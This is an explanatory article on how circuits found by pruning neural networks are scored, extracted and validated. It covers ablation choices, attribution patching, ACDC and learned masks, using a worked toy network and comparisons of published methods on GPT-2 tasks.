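# How circuits found by pruning neural networks are inspected and validated

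## What is a pruned circuit, and what can be claimed about it?

Circuit pruning is a technique in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs. A researcher picks one narrow behavior, such as completing a sentence with the right name, and removes as much of the network as possible while preserving that behavior. What remains is the circuit. The original network is called the full model, and everything in it outside the circuit is the circuit's complement. Pruning is useful because a person can draw and follow a few dozen connections, but not millions.

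A circuit that gives the right answers may be a poor guide to the full model, because part of a network can reach an answer using a mechanism the full model does not rely on. How much a circuit explains therefore depends on what the researcher removed, what replaced it, and which claim the result has to support.

### Networks as graphs

A neural network consists of many simple components that pass numbers to one another. A component's activation is the number, or list of numbers, it outputs for a given input. In a graph of the network, each component is a node, and an edge runs from one node to another when the second takes in the output of the first. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defined a circuit as a subgraph made up of a set of features and the weighted connections between them.

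Researchers choose what counts as a node. In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) studied image classifiers, using filters as nodes and kernels as edges. A filter responds to a visual pattern wherever it appears in the image, and a kernel is a small grid of weights that links one filter to another in the next layer. One filter in the third layer of the classifier AlexNet had 12,864 kernels upstream. The researchers cut these to 13, few enough to show in a single drawing, and the filter's activations still correlated highly with the originals.

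In a transformer, the architecture used by language models, the nodes are usually attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP blocks, which process each position separately. Every component adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which later components read. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) writes the input to component i as the sum y₀ + y₁ + … + yᵢ₋₁, where y₀ is the embedded text and each other term is the output of an earlier component. Each term is an edge, so the number of edges grows quickly with the number of components. The paper counts 3.88 million edges in CodeLlama-13B, a model that writes code. Dividing the model into smaller nodes also makes the graph larger. The models examined in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) had between 234 and 1,188 heads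 and MLP blocks, but at least 229,376 nodes when each neuron inside the MLP blocks was counted separately.

A mask records the outcome of pruning as a set of switches, one for each component or edge, set to 1 to keep it or 0 to remove it. Some methods set the switches by ranking importance scores, which estimate how much each removal would hurt. Bhaskar and colleagues trained the switches directly, letting them take values between 0 and 1 during training and rounding them at the end.

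### Pruning to compress and pruning to explain

Pruning is much older than the search for circuits. In 1988 Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, trimmed small networks by estimating how much the error would grow without each unit and deleting the least relevant one. Their equations multiplied each unit's output by a coefficient, 1 for a normal unit and 0 for a silent one, which is what is now called a mask. They wanted faster learning and better generalization, but also a way to understand a network through a few "rules". In one test, a network sorted toy trains into eastbound and westbound from seven features. Trimming the inputs to two left a minimal working set in all 100 runs, though not always the same one, because either of two pairs of features was enough. The work on circuits in image models began separately, and by hand. In 2020 Olah and colleagues read the weights of the classifier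 InceptionV1 and found, for instance, that the strong positive weights between an early curve detector and a later one formed a curve. Hamblin and colleagues then used pruning to automate that kind of tracing.

Most pruning in between was for compression, which aims to make a network smaller or faster while keeping its accuracy similar. Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020), in *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, surveyed 81 papers and found that nearly all the methods followed one loop: train the network, score its parts, prune the low scorers, train again to recover accuracy, and often repeat. In their notation, pruning turns a model f(x; W) into f(x; M ⊙ W′), where x is the input, W the original weights, M the mask, and ⊙ multiplication entry by entry. The prime on W′ means that the surviving weights may differ from the originals.

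That freedom is an advantage for compression. In *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression*, Wagner, Roux and colleagues (2025) removed half the weights of the language model LLaMA-3-8B and measured a perplexity of 9.14 (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). Adjusting the remaining weights lowered it to 7.68. Some compression methods, including Wanda, which they used to choose the weights to remove, leave the remaining weights unchanged. Many recent methods avoid retraining a whole large language model because it takes so much computation.

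When pruning is used to explain a network, the surviving weights must keep their original values. Retraining them could build a new solution, and a diagram of that solution would explain the retrained network instead of the original. Hamblin and colleagues required every weight in the circuit to keep its original value or become zero, so that whatever they extracted already existed in the network. Bhaskar and colleagues froze the model's weights and trained only the mask. Even with frozen weights, the full model may not rely on the parts that pruning keeps.

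### Corrupted inputs and ablation

When a researcher removes a node, the components downstream still need a value in place of its output. Ablation means supplying that substitute value, and a mask does not fully specify a circuit until the researcher states which one is used.

Many experiments take the substitute from a second input. The first, clean input is one on which the model should show the behavior, and the second, corrupted input is a matched version altered so that the right answer changes or disappears. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) gives an example from indirect object identification, a well-studied task. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", and the right completion is "Mary". The corrupted prompt has the same structure but three different names, so no name is the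 obvious completion. Clean prompts like this one make up the task distribution, the set of inputs on which the researcher defines the behavior and looks for the circuit.

What an activation patching experiment can detect depends on the choice of corrupted prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the example prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from a prompt about the Louvre reveals the components that handle the landmark. Patching in activations from an Italian version of the prompt reveals the components that handle the language, but may not affect recall of the fact.

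Three kinds of ablation are common:

- Zero ablation replaces the activation with 0. It is the simplest, but zero has no special meaning inside most networks, and the components downstream may never have received it in training.
- Mean ablation inserts the component's average activation over some set of inputs.
- Resample ablation inserts the component's activation on another input, often the corrupted partner of the clean one.

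Miller and colleagues point out that mean and resample ablation erase only the information that varies across the chosen inputs and keep what is constant, such as the general grammar of the prompts. Mean ablation measures the effect of one average activation, while resample ablation averages the effects of many real ones. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) draws this distinction in explaining why resampling is probably the most principled choice. Zero ablation is not always the most damaging method. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found it significantly less damaging than mean ablation in image classifiers.

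Even methods that prune edges differ in what they substitute for a missing edge. Bhaskar and colleagues use the activation from the corrupted input, while the evaluations in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) use zero unless otherwise stated. The same mask therefore produces different computations under the two procedures. Ablating a node sends the substitute to every component downstream of it, whereas ablating an edge changes the input of only one component.

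### A toy network

Simple arithmetic shows how much these choices matter. Take a network with four components, A, B, C and D, and the output

y = 4·min(1, a + b) + d

where a, b and d are the activations of A, B and D. A and B both detect the cue, the part of the input that calls for the behavior, so a = b = 1 on clean inputs and a = b = 0 on corrupted ones. The cap at 1 means that either detector is enough by itself. C is idle and has no effect on the output. D always outputs d = 1, whatever the input. The full model therefore gives y = 5 on clean inputs and y = 1 on corrupted ones.

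The table gives the output on a clean input after each ablation. The means come from an equal mix of clean and corrupted inputs, so A and B each have a mean activation of 0.5.

| Ablated | Zero | Mean | Resample from corrupted input |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A and B | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Zero ablation makes D look important, although D carries no information about the cue. Mean ablation makes the two detectors together look useless, because their half-strength signals add up to the cap. If a researcher instead drew one input at random from the same mix and took both activations from it, the output would be 5 half the time and 1 the other half, averaging 3. Ablating A alone, by any method, does not reveal that A does anything.

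The same network shows the harm in retraining. If A and B are deleted and the rest of the network is trained, C could learn to detect the cue and add 4 to the output. The pruned network would again give 5 and 1, but its diagram would show C in this role, though C does nothing in the full model.

### Behavior, dependence and mechanism

A researcher can make three increasingly strong claims about how a circuit relates to the full model.

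The behavior claim is that the circuit reproduces the full model's output on the task distribution. Researchers test this by ablating the rest of the model and comparing outputs. How closely the outputs match is usually called faithfulness. The dependence claim is that the full model relies on the circuit's components for the behavior. Researchers test this by ablating the circuit, leaving the rest of the model intact, and checking whether the behavior breaks. The mechanism claim is that the components do in the circuit what they do in the full model. This claim concerns the intermediate steps, so final outputs alone are not enough to determine whether it is true.

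In the toy network, the circuit made of A and D passes the behavior test perfectly. With B and C zero-ablated, it gives 5 on clean inputs and 1 on corrupted ones. But if we run the full model on a clean input and resample A and D from a corrupted one, the output stays at 5 because B is still there. So the behavior claim is true of this circuit, but the dependence claim is not. A circuit made of B and D would pass the behavior test equally well.

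Heimersheim and Nanda describe this pattern as an OR gate, and it occurs in real language models. On the task with John and Mary, a backup head takes over when researchers ablate one of the heads that supply the name. Backup heads usually compensate only partly, so ablation tends to understate the original head's importance without hiding it completely.

Conversely, a model can depend on a circuit that does not reproduce the model's behavior on its own. Ablating A and B together, by zero or by resampling, breaks the toy network's response to the cue, so the full model depends on the pair. But A and B alone, with D set to zero, give 4 and 0 where the full model gives 5 and 1. Both tests are therefore necessary, and real circuits seldom do well on both while staying small. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in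 behavior, and attributes the shortfall partly to redundant pathways.

A circuit can pass both tests and still leave the mechanism undetermined. In the toy network, the detectors are backups for each other. A second network, with output 4·min(a, b) + d, needs both detectors to fire to raise its output. Both networks give 5 on clean inputs and 1 on corrupted ones, and both fall from 5 to 1 when a researcher zero-ablates A and B together. Ablating A alone would tell them apart, since the output stays at 5 in the toy network and drops to 1 in the second, but a test of the whole circuit at once doesn't include that ablation.

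Li and Subramani found a related gap in five language models across six tasks. For most of the tasks, ablating the task's circuit of heads and MLP blocks hurt accuracy more than ablating a random set of the same size and composition, which is good evidence that the models depend on these components. But with one method of scoring components, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. With a second method, the difference was 5.4 points. The models used the components largely for work that many tasks share, so the ablations revealed little about how a model solves any particular task. Circuits of single neurons were much more specific to their tasks, which suggests that the problem comes partly from using nodes as large as heads and MLP blocks.

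Evidence from behavior alone is weaker still, because equally accurate networks can differ internally. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small recurrent networks to report whether the number of ones so far in a sequence was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then looked for the smallest set of internal units that carried the answer in each network. A set qualified if replacing its activations with those from another sequence made the network give that sequence's answer more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three, and one needed four.

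Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use the terms of causal inference to argue that an ablation supports a claim about its effect on the output for the prompts tested, but doesn't show that the circuit is the only place where the behavior could be located. Published work often ignores this distinction. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, audited ten papers and found none with a section on the assumptions under which its test scores would be evidence for a causal claim. They chose the ten papers deliberately, so the result doesn't estimate the rate across the field, but a second audit of 30 papers by two human coders gave a result in the same direction.

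## How does pruning score the parts and choose which to keep?

A network has too many possible subsets of components to test each one when searching for a circuit. Hamblin and colleagues reduced one AlexNet filter to 13 kernels, and there are more than 10⁴³ ways to choose that many from the original set. Researchers instead estimate each component's importance separately and keep the highest scorers, remove components one at a time while monitoring the output, or train all the switches of a mask together. These methods can find different circuits even in a network as small as the toy one above.

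### A score from one gradient

The plainest importance score is the measured effect of an ablation. Let L be a number that measures the behavior. A common choice is the logit difference, which is the model's raw score (its logit) for the right next word minus its raw score for a wrong one. Let e be the activation that passes along an edge, with the value e_clean on the clean input and e_corr on the corrupted one. Ablating this edge while everything else runs on the clean input changes the metric by

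ΔL = L(e_corr) − L(e_clean)

Measuring ΔL takes one forward pass (a run of the model from input to output) for every edge. GPT-2 Small, the 2019 language model on which most of these methods were first tried, has about 32,000 edges between its heads and MLP blocks, and larger models have millions.

A gradient gives an estimate of all these effects at once. Near the clean value, a smooth function follows its Taylor expansion:

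L(e_corr) = L(e_clean) + (e_corr − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e + terms in higher powers of the change

Dropping the higher terms and subtracting L(e_clean) from both sides leaves the first-order score:

ΔL ≈ (e_corr − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e

The first factor is the change the ablation makes to the activation. The second is the gradient at the clean input, which measures how strongly the metric responds to a small change in the activation. When the activation is a list of numbers, the dot means multiplying the two factors entry by entry and adding the products.

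This estimate is called attribution patching. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied it to edges and called the method edge attribution patching (EAP). They rank all edges by the absolute value of the score and keep the top k. The calculation needs two forward passes, one clean and one corrupted, and one backward pass, which computes the gradients for the whole network. One backward pass is enough because each component in a transformer reads a sum of earlier outputs, so all edges entering the same input share one gradient and differ only in their change in activation.

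The ranking doesn't determine k, the number of edges to keep. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), a study of a language model that is not a transformer, describes a binary search over the ranked list for the smallest set of edges that reaches a chosen level of performance. The search works as long as adding edges doesn't make the circuit worse.

The estimate fails when the gradient is zero, which rules out the KL divergence, a popular metric for comparing a circuit's predictions with the full model's. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. With nothing ablated, the two sets of predictions are identical, so the divergence is 0, its minimum. The gradient at a minimum is zero, so every edge would score 0. Syed and colleagues avoided this by using metrics specific to each task, such as the logit difference.

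### Older scores and newer variants

If the substitute value is zero, the change in activation is −e, and the first-order formula gives scores that researchers first devised to compress networks. Hamblin and colleagues adapted three of these scores to circuits in image classifiers by replacing the training loss with f, the activation of the filter they wanted to explain. The table gives the formulas for a single weight w or activation a, or for an edge with activation e. Methods then rank the parts by the absolute value of their scores.

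| Score | Formula | Substitute value |
|---|---|---|
| Weight magnitude | w | none, as no ablation is estimated |
| SNIP | w · ∂f/∂w | weight set to zero |
| ActGrad | a · ∂f/∂a | activation set to zero |
| FORCE | SNIP, recomputed after each of several rounds of pruning | weight set to zero |
| Attribution patching | (e_corr − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e, at the clean input | activation on the corrupted input |
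| Integrated gradients | (e_corr − e_clean) · average of ∂L/∂e between the two inputs | activation on the corrupted input |

For a whole kernel, SNIP averages |w · ∂f/∂w| over the kernel's weights w, and ActGrad averages |a · ∂f/∂a| over the activations a in the kernel's activation map. For a single connection that multiplies its input x by w, the two scores are equal, because a = w·x and ∂f/∂w = x · ∂f/∂a. They differ for kernels only because they take absolute values over different entries. That may be why Hamblin and colleagues found little difference between them, while both did better than weight magnitude.

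A SNIP score estimates what a weight contributes in the full model, but a circuit has to work after most of that model has been removed. FORCE addresses this by removing some of the weights, recomputing the scores in the smaller network, and repeating until it reaches the target size, without retraining in between.

Integrated gradients tackles the fact that one gradient describes only one point. As an activation moves from its corrupted to its clean value, the slope of the metric can change, so the method averages the slope along the way:

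score = (e_corr − e_clean) · (1/m) · Σ ∂L/∂e, summed over m points between the two inputs

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined integrated gradients with edge attribution patching (EAP) to form EAP-IG, which averages gradients over m points. With m = 1 it reduces to EAP. They tried values of m from 2 to 50 on three tasks. With m = 2 the circuit for one task was unfaithful, but every larger value they tried gave similarly high faithfulness. They used five points, which makes the method five times slower than EAP. Earlier guidance for integrated gradients had recommended 20 to 300 points to get within 5% of the exact value. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, presents attribution patching, EAP and EAP-IG as successive attempts to reduce the computation activation patching requires and then to improve the weak faithfulness of its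 faster substitute.

### The scores on the toy network

The toy network outputs y = 4·min(1, a + b) + d. On a clean input, a + b = 2, which is above the cap of 1. A small change in a or b therefore doesn't change y, so both gradients are 0.

| Component | ActGrad | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients | Real effect of resampling it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
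| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

ActGrad ranks D first because its activation of 1 feeds straight into the output. A circuit containing only D outputs 1 on every input, regardless of the cue. Attribution patching gives D a score of 0, which is right for this choice of ablation, but its scores don't distinguish the detectors from the idle component C.

Integrated gradients averages the slope as both detectors rise together from 0 on the corrupted input to 1 on the clean one. The slope with respect to each detector is 4 until they reach 0.5, where their sum hits the cap, and 0 after that. The average slope is 2 and each activation changes by 1, so A and B score 2 each. The scores add up to 4, exactly the difference between the outputs of 5 and 1. Approximating the average with five evenly spaced points ending at the clean input would give 1.6 instead of 2, but still rank the components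 correctly. A single point at the clean input gives 0, as in plain attribution patching. A single point at the corrupted input would give 4 each, overstating their joint effect by a factor of two.

An importance score can be a poor estimate of the effect of a single ablation and still rank parts usefully. The last two columns of the table differ for A and B. Ablating A alone changes nothing, so its score of 2 is wrong as an estimate of that effect. But 2 is more useful than the correct answer of 0 for building a circuit, because the circuit needs at least one of the detectors. Hanna and colleagues report a similar result in real models, where EAP-IG doesn't closely approximate the measured effects of patching even though its circuits are highly faithful. Backup components like A and B are one possible cause.

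FORCE would also help here, but only if its first round didn't delete both A and B. Once A alone is gone, a + b is exactly at the cap, and any weakening of B lowers the output. But A and B both start with a score of 0, so the first round could delete both.

### How well scores match real ablations

Syed and colleagues compared EAP's estimates with measured effects on a task in which a small transformer completes the documentation of a Python function. The estimates matched poorly, accounting for 27% of the variance in the measured effects (R² = 0.27). The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, so a typical estimate was about twice as large as the measured effect. To see why, they gradually moved some of the worst-estimated edges from their clean to their corrupted activations. The metric levelled off along the way, while the first-order estimate continued along its initial slope.

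Yet EAP ranked the edges well. Syed and colleagues took circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand for three tasks and measured how well each method ranked those circuits' edges above the rest. EAP did best on two of the three tasks, ahead even of a method that measures every ablation. On the task with John and Mary, only six edges from outside the hand-found circuit scored beyond ±0.25. A ranking only needs to get the order roughly right near the cutoff, so large errors in the size of the top scores don't harm it. Syed and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the hand-found circuits are themselves imperfect, so agreement with them is only indirect evidence that a method has found what the model uses.

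### Why a large weight can be useless

Weight magnitude takes the least computation of any score because it needs no data, but it can mislead people who read a network's connections directly, as Olah and colleagues did with curve detectors. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) of the AI company Anthropic measured how misleading weight magnitude can be in a language model. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and rewrote it as about 331 million direct connections between units that a person can interpret, such as a connection from an input token (a word or piece of a word) to the score of a possible next token. Each of these "virtual weights" is a product of the model's weight matrices.

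All these connections pass through a residual stream of only 256 numbers, so they can't be set independently, and some end up large by accident. The largest direct connection from the token "IN", in capitals, raises the score of the ending "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this connection affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. Turner and colleagues call such irrelevant or harmful connections interference weights.

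They scored every connection by its effectiveness, an estimate of how much the model's predictions would change without it:

effectiveness = ½ · E[Var_p(a)]

Here a is the amount the connection adds to each token's logit, p is the model's probability for each token, Var_p is the variance of a weighted by those probabilities, and E is the average over the training text. The formula uses the variance because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. It approximates the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the connection. The first-order term of a KL divergence is zero when the two predictions are the same, so the estimate uses the second-order term.

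For a connection of weight w that carries a source activation s to the logit of one token j, the formula becomes

½ · w² · E[s² · p_j(1 − p_j)]

The formula multiplies the size of the weight by how active the source is and by how uncertain the model's prediction of token j is at those moments. If other parts of the model always make j implausible when the source is active, p_j is near 0 and even a very large weight has almost no effect. The connection from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective connections from "IN".

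Turner and colleagues also measured helpfulness, the rise in the model's prediction error when they ablate a connection. Helpful and harmful connections occurred at all weight sizes. Effectiveness predicted helpfulness better than weight size did. The most effective connections were overwhelmingly helpful, though helpful and harmful ones were mixed in the middle of the range. In a model whose error was 3.38 nats (a unit based on natural logarithms), removing the 70% of connections with the lowest effectiveness raised the error by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Pruning by weight size raised the error far more at every level.

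Some large weights are not accidental. For one unit that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights led to sensible continuations and were quite helpful. The better score still didn't produce a small circuit, because nearly half of a random sample of connections were helpful on average, which leaves tens of millions to interpret in a one-layer model. Turner and colleagues suspect that no score would do much better and that the model needs to be divided into different units instead. Their study covers one tiny model, and its virtual weights are not parameters that anyone could delete from the original network, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger models.

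### Removing edges one at a time

A direct search avoids the approximation by running each ablation. The best-known algorithm is Automatic Circuit Discovery, or ACDC, which Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, built to automate what researchers had been doing by hand. It starts with the full graph G as its working graph H and moves backward from the output. At each node it takes the incoming edges in turn:

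1. Replace the edge's activation with its value on the corrupted input, leaving all earlier removals in place.
2. Run the model and compute D(G‖H′), the average KL divergence between the full model's predictions and those of the working graph without this edge.
3. If D(G‖H′) − D(G‖H) is below a threshold τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise put it back.

A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. Because earlier removals stay in place, ACDC can detect when removing a component's backup has made that component necessary. A one-time score can't detect this.

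Suppose the search runs on the toy network with a threshold of 0.5, measures the change in output instead of the KL divergence, and begins with A. Resampling A leaves the output at 5, so the search removes A. Resampling B then lowers the output to 1, a change of 4, so B stays. Resampling C doesn't change the output, and neither does resampling D, which outputs 1 on both inputs, so the search removes both and keeps only B. With zero ablation, removing D would lower the output by 1, so the search would keep B and D. If the search had begun with B, it would have kept A instead of B. The algorithm can remove either detector without changing the output but must then keep the other, and the finished circuit doesn't show that the choice was arbitrary.

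The order is therefore a setting of the method. Conmy and colleagues went from later layers to earlier ones and from higher-numbered heads to lower-numbered ones, and in one of their tasks a different order changed the result. The threshold τ limits how much each removal can worsen the metric, but not how much all the removals can worsen it together. A thousand removals that each worsen it by slightly less than τ can together worsen it by almost a thousand times τ.

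The rule also discards any edge whose removal improves the metric, because the change is negative and always falls below the threshold. This can exclude parts that work against the behavior. GPT-2 Small has several "negative" heads that lower the score of the right name in the John and Mary task. When Conmy and colleagues used the logit difference as the metric, ACDC never recovered these heads. With the KL divergence, which counts any departure from the full model as an error, it recovered them only at very small thresholds. A circuit without such heads may do the task better than the full model but describe that model less accurately.

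ACDC performed well when its settings, including the type of ablation, suited the task. In one task, GPT-2 Small has to continue text like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges, all of which earlier manual work had already identified. Conmy and colleagues also tested ACDC on two tiny transformers that a program called Tracr had compiled from known algorithms, so the correct circuits were certain. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly at any threshold with zero ablation, but performed poorly on both with corrupted activations.

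### Training a mask

Scoring and direct search both make decisions about individual components. A learned mask makes them jointly. Bhaskar and colleagues state the problem as finding the circuit C within the full graph G that minimizes

E[D(p_G ‖ p_C)], subject to 1 − |C|/|G| ≥ c

where p_G and p_C are the predictions of the full model and the circuit, D is the KL divergence, |C| and |G| count edges, and c is the share of edges to remove. In practice the constraint becomes a penalty, and training minimizes output error plus λ times circuit size. The price λ sets how much error the researcher will accept to save one component.

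Training needs gradients, and a switch that can only be 0 or 1 has none, since it can't move by a small amount. The usual remedy is to let each switch z take any value from 0 to 1 and mix the two activations:

z · e_clean + (1 − z) · e_corr

The toy network shows how rounding the switches after training can go wrong. With the detectors' switches at z_A and z_B, the output on a clean input is 4·min(1, z_A + z_B) + 1. Setting both switches to 0.5 gives a perfect output of 5 at a total size of 1, and so does setting one to 1 and the other to 0, so the objective scores the two settings equally. But if training ends with both switches slightly below 0.5, rounding turns both off and the output falls to 1.

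Many methods discourage such partial settings by adding randomness. If each detector is independently on half the time, both are off in a quarter of the draws, and the average output falls to 4. Keeping one detector always on and the other always off gives 5 every time, with the same average number of detectors on. Training on random draws therefore favors switches that are always on or always off.

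The standard way to produce these draws is the hard concrete distribution. For every switch, training adjusts a single number, log α. Each draw then works as follows:

1. Pick u at random between 0 and 1.
2. Compute s = σ((log u − log(1 − u) + log α)/β), where σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how sharp the result is.
3. Stretch s to a slightly wider range, from γ below 0 to ζ above 1, and cut off whatever lies outside 0 and 1.

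The cutting makes many draws exactly 0 or 1, while those in between still have a gradient with respect to log α. The size penalty is the probability that the switch isn't 0, which equals σ(log α − β·log(−γ/ζ)). This probability varies smoothly with log α, unlike the number of open switches.

At the end, every switch must be fixed at 0 or 1. Bhaskar and colleagues round at a threshold such as 0.5. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery*, keep a component if log α > β·log(−γ/ζ). Comparing this rule with the penalty shows that it keeps components whose switches are more likely than not to be non-zero. A switch just above this cutoff was exactly 0 in almost half of its draws and often a small fraction in the others, but rounding turns it fully on, while a partly on switch just below the cutoff is turned off. The resulting circuit may seldom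 have run in exactly that form during training, so only measurements made after rounding describe it.

### What different methods mask

Subnetwork probing was the first mask-based method researchers used to find circuits. Cao, Sanh and Rush introduced it in 2021 to find a subnetwork whose activations still let a simple classifier read linguistic information. Conmy and colleagues adapted it to find circuits by removing the classifier, training the mask so that the subnetwork's predictions matched the full model's, and replacing masked activations with corrupted ones instead of zeros.

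Edge Pruning, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, gives a switch to every edge. It controls the size of the circuit with the penalty

λ₁·(t − s) + λ₂·(t − s)²

where s is the share of edges removed so far and t is a target that rises during training. The two prices λ₁ and λ₂ also change during training, and they rise for as long as the circuit is too large. A second set of switches covers whole nodes, and an edge is open only if its own switch and that of its source node are both on. Without the node switches, training tended to stall while the circuit was still large. Masking edges is expensive in memory because each component now reads its own mixture of earlier outputs, and the program must store those outputs separately instead of as one running total. On CodeLlama-13B the researchers needed 32 high-end graphics processors. They obtained a circuit of only 1,041 edges that evaluated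 logical expressions with 79.25% accuracy, against 82% for the full model.

DiscoGP, from Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, masks individual weights as well as edges. It also deals with partial switches in another way, called a straight-through estimator:

m = [1(s > 0.5) − s] + s

The term 1(s > 0.5) is 1 if s exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise. In the forward pass the two copies of s cancel, so the switch m is always exactly 0 or 1. In the backward pass the program treats the bracket as a constant, so the gradient flows through the remaining s as if the switch were soft, which means it isn't the true gradient.

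The loss in DiscoGP has three parts:

L = L_faith + λ_c · L_complete + λ_s · L_sparse

The first term rewards the circuit for giving the full model's answer. The second, for completeness, penalizes the circuit if its complement, formed by reversing every switch, does better than guessing. The third is the share of weights and edges that remain. The completeness term addresses the problem of the two detectors, because a circuit that keeps only B leaves A working in the complement. But since the mask was trained to pass this test, a later test on the complement is weaker as independent evidence.

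The parts a method masks determine which parts of the circuit can become simple. On the John and Mary task, Yu and colleagues found that a mask over weights alone kept only 1.87% of the weights in GPT-2 Small but left 93.6% of the nodes and all of the edges in use, too many to draw as a small diagram. DiscoGP's combined mask kept 1.79% of the weights, 17.3% of the nodes and 2.03% of the edges, and its circuit answered every test prompt correctly.

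The method Haider and colleagues published in December 2025 prunes nodes instead of edges. It places switches on whole attention and MLP blocks, on heads, and on single neurons, and trains them all in one run. If the switch for a block ends up off, the method turns off everything inside it. It used 6.3 GB of memory, against 33.4 GB for Edge Pruning and 72.8 GB for EAP. The finished mask lists the necessary parts, but Haider and colleagues note that it doesn't show which of them exchange information.

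Their results also show how a size penalty affects which parts are kept. The circuit for the John and Mary task kept all 12 MLP blocks but only 21 of the 144 heads. This difference may reflect the penalty rather than the model, because the researchers had set the coefficient at 3.0 for heads and 0.1 for MLP blocks. Comparisons between tasks are safer, since the coefficients stayed the same. A task about choosing "he" or "she" to match a name needed only 3 of the 12 MLP blocks.

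### How the methods compare

Each new method came with evidence that it beat the previous ones. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC matched circuits found by hand better overall than subnetwork probing and an older gradient-based score for attention heads. Later that year, Syed and colleagues reported that EAP did better than ACDC with a fraction of the computation.

In 2024 Bhaskar and colleagues scored circuits by their KL divergence from the full model, rather than by agreement with hand-found circuits, and measured it on examples that the search had not used. They used a varied version of the John and Mary task with 30 sentence templates and had each method remove about 96.6% of the edges. With 200 examples for the search, Edge Pruning reached a divergence of 0.25 in 46 minutes, ACDC reached 0.92 in more than five hours, and EAP reached 3.47 in 21 seconds. For comparison, picking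 one of the two names at random gives 0.69. EAP was no longer faster on large datasets. With 100,000 examples it took over three hours, while Edge Pruning took 51 minutes. On simpler tasks with one template or only two possible answers, the differences between the methods were much smaller.

Yu and colleagues reported an even wider gap the same year. In their test, the circuit ACDC found for the John and Mary task got 51.6% of answers right, about the same as guessing, while DiscoGP's got 100%. But they evaluated circuits by setting everything outside the circuit to zero, whereas ACDC had chosen its edges by inserting corrupted activations. Part of the gap therefore comes from changing the ablation method between search and test, rather than from the quality of the search.

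In the most recent of these comparisons, by Haider and colleagues, no method is best overall. The table shows the KL divergence from GPT-2 Small (lower is better) with roughly 94–97% of edges removed.

| Method | John and Mary task | Pronoun task | Year task |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 2.447 | 0.148 | 0.086 |
| Edge Pruning | 0.360 | not run | 0.039 |
| Node pruning | 0.600 | 0.490 | 0.006 |

Each method ranks first in one column. The missing entry is due to a software problem, so EAP beat only node pruning on the pronoun task. The researchers also had to convert their node circuits into equivalent numbers of edges to make the comparison. EAP's divergence on the John and Mary task is about a third lower here than in the tests by Bhaskar and colleagues at almost the same circuit size, so numbers from different papers aren't directly comparable. MIB, a shared benchmark built for such comparisons,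 removes some of these differences in setup.

Combining methods may matter more than choosing between them. Syed and colleagues found that running ACDC on the edges left by EAP improved on EAP alone. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, a 2025 workshop paper, uses attribution patching to discard most of the graph and then trains an edge mask on the rest. It reports that this takes 46% less time than baseline methods with no loss of faithfulness. In the John and Mary task, the hybrid also kept the heads that stop the model from repeating the wrong name, which attribution patching alone drops when the circuit has to be very small. But the mask can't restore an edge that attribution patching has already discarded. In the toy network, where attribution patching gives both detectors a score of 0, the first stage could discard every edge that matters.

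## What can diagrams and interactive viewers show?

A mask lists the parts of the network that pruning kept. To work out what those parts do together, researchers draw them as a graph and attach pictures or text samples to the nodes, so that readers can guess what each node detects. Claims about how a circuit works often begin with such a drawing. But the mask doesn't determine which edges are too weak to include or which examples represent a node, so researchers have to choose, and their choices can mislead readers even when the circuit itself is sound.

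### From scores to a drawing

Hamblin and colleagues combined pruning scores with a drawing tool because they thought earlier diagrams left out too much. A well-known diagram by Olah and colleagues, for example, shows a car detector built from detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies. It omits every other connection into the car detector, so a reader can't tell how much of the detector's activity these three connections account for. It also doesn't show how the network detects the wheels. Hamblin and colleagues pruned first, measured how well the circuit preserved a filter's activity, and then drew the whole circuit back to the pixels.

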